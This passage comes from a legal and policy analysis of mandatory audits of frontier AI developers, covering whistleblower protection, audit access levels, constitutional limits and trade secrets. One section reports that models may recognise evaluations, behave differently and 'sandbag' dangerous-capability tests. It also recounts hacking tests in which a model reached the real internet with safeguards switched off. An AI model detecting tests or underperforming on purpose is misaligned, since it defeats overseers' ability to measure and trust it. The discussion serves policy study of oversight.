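Auditors also depend on employees who will speak openly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns.

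The public evidence does not show who is right. If OpenAI is right, its staff did not know or did not follow the rules for sharing secrets with an outside evaluator. If Korbak is right, the company punished the kind of conversation that an audit needs. Either way, other employees may become more careful with METR.

A statute could reduce the uncertainty by stating what employees may tell an auditor and forbidding retaliation against them for doing so. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger, but it does not mention private evaluators. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

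David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his argument that the companies' culture is a deeper problem than particular rules or laws. An auditor can learn something about culture from private interviews, but only if interviewees think they won't lose their jobs for talking.

### How much access an audit needs

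Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each with more access and therefore more reliable conclusions:

- At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing several versions of one system and reading a limited set of internal documents.
- The second takes months. The auditor can remove a model's safeguards, interview staff across the company, repeat a sample of its tests and check that the model under audit is the one customers actually use.
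- The third is a commitment of several years, with full access to every model and authority to look into anything.
- The fourth adds continuous checks strong enough to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

Audits at the first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third and fourth levels were not yet technically possible. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading developers as a near-term goal. METR tested no models in its October review and had less access than even the first level normally provides. Its longer study had some features of the second level.

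A bill that requires only "an audit" could produce anything from a reading of company documents to a long investigation. Congress would do better to list the records, staff and systems that an auditor can demand access to. Otherwise, the developer will probably define the scope in its contract with the auditor.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent rules. Khan points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and no profession of certified assessors. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the missing methods with the companies it measures. Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled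 in June 2026.

An auditor can do useful work before anyone agrees on a standard. It can check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether the results support its conclusions and whether it followed its own plan. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR checked whether the results supported the company's conclusions. Professional judgement is also a normal part of auditing, even in accounting.

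The lack of a standard is a much better objection to letting an audit decide whether a company may release a model. If two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, a developer could fairly complain that the result depended on the choice of auditor. Congress could start by requiring audits that only produce findings, and attach heavier consequences to particular tests as assessors come to agree on them.

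### When a clean audit is wrong

A favourable report may make people trust a model that does not deserve it, partly because the model may detect that it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has found that its models sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently, and has warned that they could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

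The tests can also be flawed. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, covers a research post in which Anthropic acknowledged that results may change with small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice. If an auditor accepts the developer's tests, the audit will have the same flaws.

Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can be accurate about what it examined but still give a false picture of the company as a whole. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while staff use a more powerful one with fewer safeguards. The developer might give the model a new tool the week after the audit. Or the developer might secure its public service but protect the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

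Auditors can limit this damage by stating how much access they had, what they assumed and which changes would invalidate their conclusions. They can also compare behaviour in tests with training records and logs of real use, which would be harder for a model to fake. These measures help only if people read the qualifications. In accounting, the public has long taken a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, although auditors have never promised that.

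Without an audit, though, the public still has the developer's own statement that its model is safe, based on the same weak tests. An audit does more harm than that statement only if people trust it more than they should. The greatest danger therefore comes from audits that declare a model has passed. A law would encourage people to trust audits too much if it let a company advertise its model as "federally audited" or use a clean report as a defence in court.

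### The risks of letting auditors in

Every auditor with access to a model's weights or a company's security plans is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen, and suspect there are many more cases.

Testing can itself be dangerous. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet, and Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests. More audits would mean more tests of this kind, so an audit law should set security rules for the auditors too. Anthropic has since paused many tests that give models internet access and monitors some of the others in real time, Ryan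 reported.

Most auditors can do their work without taking any of the developer's material away. They can run tests on the developer's own computers and send only some of the team to read the most sensitive documents on its premises. Companies already share secrets under similar terms with financial auditors and with the specialists they hire to test their networks by attacking them.

Those precautions conflict somewhat with the lessons from Gujarat. Assigning a new auditor each year makes it harder for auditor and client to grow too close, but it also lets more people learn how a developer protects its models. A sensible compromise might be to keep an auditor for about three years, the limit in Gujarat, and have CAISI's cleared staff do the surprise checks. Developers might still go to court over compulsory searches or the loss of trade secrets.

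## Constitutional limits on compulsory audits

If Congress passed a law requiring audits, developers could no longer argue that the government lacked statutory authority, though they could still argue that the audits violated the Constitution. Congress can avoid many of these constitutional objections by drafting the law carefully, but a ban on releasing a model before approval would be hard to defend.

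### Searches of offices, records and models

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing company refused to admit a federal workplace safety inspector. A statute allowed the inspection without a warrant, but the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one. The agency could get a warrant without suspecting the company of anything, by showing a judge that it had chosen the company under a general and neutral plan.

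An AI audit law could easily meet that standard. A plan for yearly inspections of every developer above a spending threshold leaves officials little room to single out a company they dislike. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so inspectors could still arrive unannounced.

The government can inspect businesses in some industries without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard because people who enter a closely regulated trade should expect less privacy. For such inspections to be constitutional, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry and need warrantless inspections to make its rules work. The statute must also tell owners to expect inspections and limit the time, place and scope of those inspections.

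The government might argue that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, which can be inspected without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court suggested that a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could qualify despite its short history of regulation. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four industries that it had ever recognized as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. A developer would reply that Congress has barely regulated AI. Since warrants are easy to get for inspections that follow a neutral plan, Congress would gain little by relying on the exception.

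*Patel* matters more for the routine parts of an audit, such as demands for records. Los Angeles made hotels show their guest registers to the police on request, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. The decision-maker need not be a judge, and a hearing is necessary only if the owner objects.

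Suppose CAISI demanded that a developer hand over its test transcripts and a version of its model without safeguards. Under *Patel*, the developer should be able to ask a neutral decisionmaker to narrow the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. That right would be almost useless if fines of $1 million a day accumulated while the objection was pending, so the law should require a prompt ruling and suspend fines until then. It could require the developer to preserve the material in the meantime.

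The Fourth Amendment would probably still apply if private auditors conducted the audits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railroads conducted under federal regulations. A licensed auditor with statutory power to demand access would be in a similar position.

### Publishing safety reports

A law that makes a company publish information about its products compels the company to speak, which brings in the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

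- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that dictate what someone says, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

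The test a court chooses often decides the case, and that choice has become harder to predict. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies have since used that ruling to challenge warnings about scientifically disputed cancer risks.

The most useful recent decision for AI concerns climate reports. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on two Californian laws. The court let the state require large companies to publish the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It applied intermediate scrutiny to this requirement because these were facts about the company that mattered to investors. It rejected a requirement to report emissions by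 suppliers and customers, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

The court also ruled against a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and harm to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. The judges considered these value-laden opinions on a political subject and applied strict scrutiny.

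An AI safety report usually contains both kinds of statement. "The model completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts" is a fact about the company's own product, much like a figure for its emissions. "The remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is a prediction and a value judgement. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to publish risk assessments, so both could be challenged on this ground. The government could reply that an AI developer is assessing its own product, while the climate reports dealt with the whole economy's future. That is a real difference, but it is hard to call the subject uncontroversial when the president has called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax.

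Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence that disclosure works. The judges in *Sanchez* accepted studies in which compulsory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent, but nobody has comparable figures for AI safety reports.

The decision is preliminary and the panel was divided. Judge Mark Bennett would also have blocked all the emissions reports, since he did not think information becomes commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026)).

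The same appeals court is now considering California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a general summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it, but wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. In his order, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he also warned that consumers' curiosity alone is generally not a substantial enough interest. Preventing a catastrophe is a much stronger reason for disclosure than satisfying curiosity.

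The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*) and do not appear to have ruled by 5 December. Campaigners who filed a brief supporting California warned in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* (Tech Policy Press) that a win for xAI on free speech grounds would be a "roadmap" for challenging the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A narrow ruling about training data might do less damage to those laws, but developers would still cite it against them.

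Keeping a report confidential does not entirely remove the constitutional problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, even though the state had to keep the assessments confidential. The judges objected to making companies form and write down opinions about harmful content. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by having a government tester or outside auditor write the assessment, so that the developer would only have to provide access and factual records.

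### Whether a ban on release restrains speech

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it happens, and courts uphold very few of them. To challenge a licensing law as a prior restraint, a developer would first have to show that releasing a model involves speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They don't think it protects a model's weights, because these are instructions to a machine and nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, without giving the model any rights of its own.

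Courts have settled little of this. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999), an appeals court protected an encryption program's source code because programmers use such code to communicate. It did not extend that protection to object code, the form that Mark and Scher compare with weights, and the opinion is no longer binding. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. xAI argued in an April 2026 lawsuit against Colorado that restricting how a developer designs a model violates the First Amendment (Insurance Journal, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law*, 2026), but Colorado replaced the law before a judge could decide.

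Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give models strong protection. Even then, they think a licensing law could survive. They distinguish a permit system with fair procedures from a ban on publishing particular information. To impose such a ban, the government must usually show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", the test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. They think a scheme that classified AI research as secret would probably have to meet this test too.

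A permit system needs less justification, but it must have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The Supreme Court set out most of these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. Mark and Scher add that these safeguards would be unnecessary if a court considered the rules content-neutral.

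The bills in Congress differ in how well they would meet these rules. Anthropic's draft comes closest, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for the tests, so it would be open to legal challenge if the Department of Energy made developers wait for the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could bring a free speech claim while a provisional suspension was in force, but it would have to start the court case itself.

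A court might also decide that the tests depend on content, because a tester who asks a model how to make a pathogen has to judge what the answer says. The law would then face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think it could survive, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. *Holder* helps support restrictions based on future harm, but it is weaker support for a licensing law, which would delay a model for everyone. The law in *Holder* covered only help given to or coordinated with particular foreign groups.

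Opponents can also argue that rules about dangerous outputs will affect harmless ones. Mark and Scher mention an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it more malicious on unrelated subjects. A developer that retrains a model to pass a safety test might similarly change how the model discusses politics. Mark and Scher reply that the aim is to stop dangerous conduct, and that better training methods could reduce the side effects. The objection seems weak against a test that only measures a model, but stronger against a rule requiring the model to pass a test before release.

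Londoño thinks the risk of retaliation under an approval system is especially high for a product that people use to create expressive content. His argument is mainly about policy, but it has some legal support. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a mayor's wide discretion over permits for newspaper racks without first showing that the mayor had abused it. A licensing law that required officials to decide whether a model's benefits outweighed its risks would be open to the same challenge.

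Some scholars think the First Amendment is much less of an obstacle. Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's outputs are not the protected speech of its developer or user. If courts agreed, a licensing law would be far easier to defend, but Congress would be unwise to assume they will.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the government health and safety data before it could sell pesticides, and a new law let officials disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

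The result depended on what the government had promised. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After the law changed in 1978, companies knew their data might become public and chose to submit it in return for permission to sell their products, so they had no claim for compensation.

An audit law could therefore state in advance which findings officials may publish and keep everything else confidential. But a court might not extend the second part of *Monsanto* to AI. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government cited it to justify taking part of farmers' raisin crops in exchange for letting them sell the rest. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison, writing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The government would have to convince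 a court that a frontier model is dangerous in the way a pesticide is, which should be possible for a model that can help make a biological weapon. Publishing commercial details that have little to do with the danger, such as a training method, would be harder to justify.

In its lawsuit over AB 2013, xAI argued that California was taking its "fiercely protected" trade secrets without compensation, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The judge found the claim too abstract at this stage (Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026)). A developer would have a better case if it identified a specific, valuable secret and showed how publication would reveal it.

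Confidential access is much easier to defend, because a secret keeps most of its value if only a few people learn it and none of them may use or repeat it. Federal officials can already go to prison for leaking trade secrets. Congress should put private auditors under the same duty and bar them from working for a competitor soon after an audit. *Monsanto* also suggests that the usual remedy for a taking is money, so a developer might win compensation without stopping the audit.

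### Private auditors with public power

Congress may not hand government power to a private body that the government does not control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected particularly to giving companies power over their competitors. Four years later, it allowed private boards to propose coal prices because a government agency supervised them and made the decisions.

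The Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services in poor and rural areas. A private non-profit estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the non-profit only advised the commission, which kept the power to decide.

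The FRONTIER Act's use of licensed auditors should be constitutional under this rule, because only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. A law that made release depend on an auditor's signature would be much more doubtful, unless the developer could appeal to an official who would review the evidence from scratch. Congress should also keep developers from controlling the body that writes the audit standards, because developers would then be making rules for their rivals.

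The law is less certain on how far a private body may investigate and punish. In 2024 an appeals court held that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power to enforce its rules without federal supervision. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in June 2025 and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. An AI law would avoid most of this dispute if it left warrants, subpoenas and fines to the government.

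### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases in federal court. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to try some fraud cases before its own judges, and it fined the investment fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 after one such trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the charge resembled a common-law fraud claim and the fine was meant to punish him.

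A developer accused of lying to an auditor could make much the same argument. Missing the deadline for a safety report looks less like fraud, and *Atlas Roofing* (1977) let an agency impose fines for breaking workplace safety rules. *Jarkesy* did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, but interpreted it so narrowly that a careful Congress would not rely on it.

In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Court upheld a safer method by eight votes to one: the commission may find a company liable and calculate a penalty without a jury, provided the company has to pay only after a new jury trial. The ruling depended on the orders' "very limited effect", according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). Justice Thomas objected that AT&T and Verizon had paid because they believed in good faith that the orders required it. An AI law should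 therefore state plainly that a developer may refuse to pay until a jury has heard the case.

This would slow enforcement, and a developer might release several models before a trial. But the Seventh Amendment does not apply in state courts or to state agencies, so New York's new office can still impose its daily fines.

### Ranking the forms of audit by legal risk

Confidential testing has the lowest legal risk because the developer doesn't have to publish anything or wait for permission, and its secrets stay with people who must protect them. In *Sanchez*, the judges suggested that California could estimate suppliers' emissions itself instead of making companies publish them, and a government test of a model follows the same approach. Testers would still need a lawful way to demand access, and the developer would need a chance to object.

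On-site inspection intrudes more on the company because inspectors may see files and systems unrelated to safety. But the law on inspections is fairly settled, and an agency that loses one dispute can usually return with a warrant or a narrower request.

Requiring developers to publish reports is riskier than inspecting them, although it seems much milder. A warrant does not excuse a free speech violation, and the rules on compelled disclosure are changing quickly in the courts that cover most American frontier developers. The risk is modest for test results and much higher for predictions about catastrophe. Congress should write the publication duty so that the rest of the law can survive without it. The judges in *Sanchez* sent back the question of whether California's valid emissions rules could stand without the invalid ones, even though the statute has a severability clause.

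Licensing carries the highest risk. It combines the trade secret problem with a possible prior restraint, and a developer that could lose a launch has more reason to sue than one that has to file a report. Mark and Scher may well be right that a court would uphold a narrow licensing law with strict deadlines. But a judge could suspend the whole scheme during the case, and developers could then release the models it was meant to stop.
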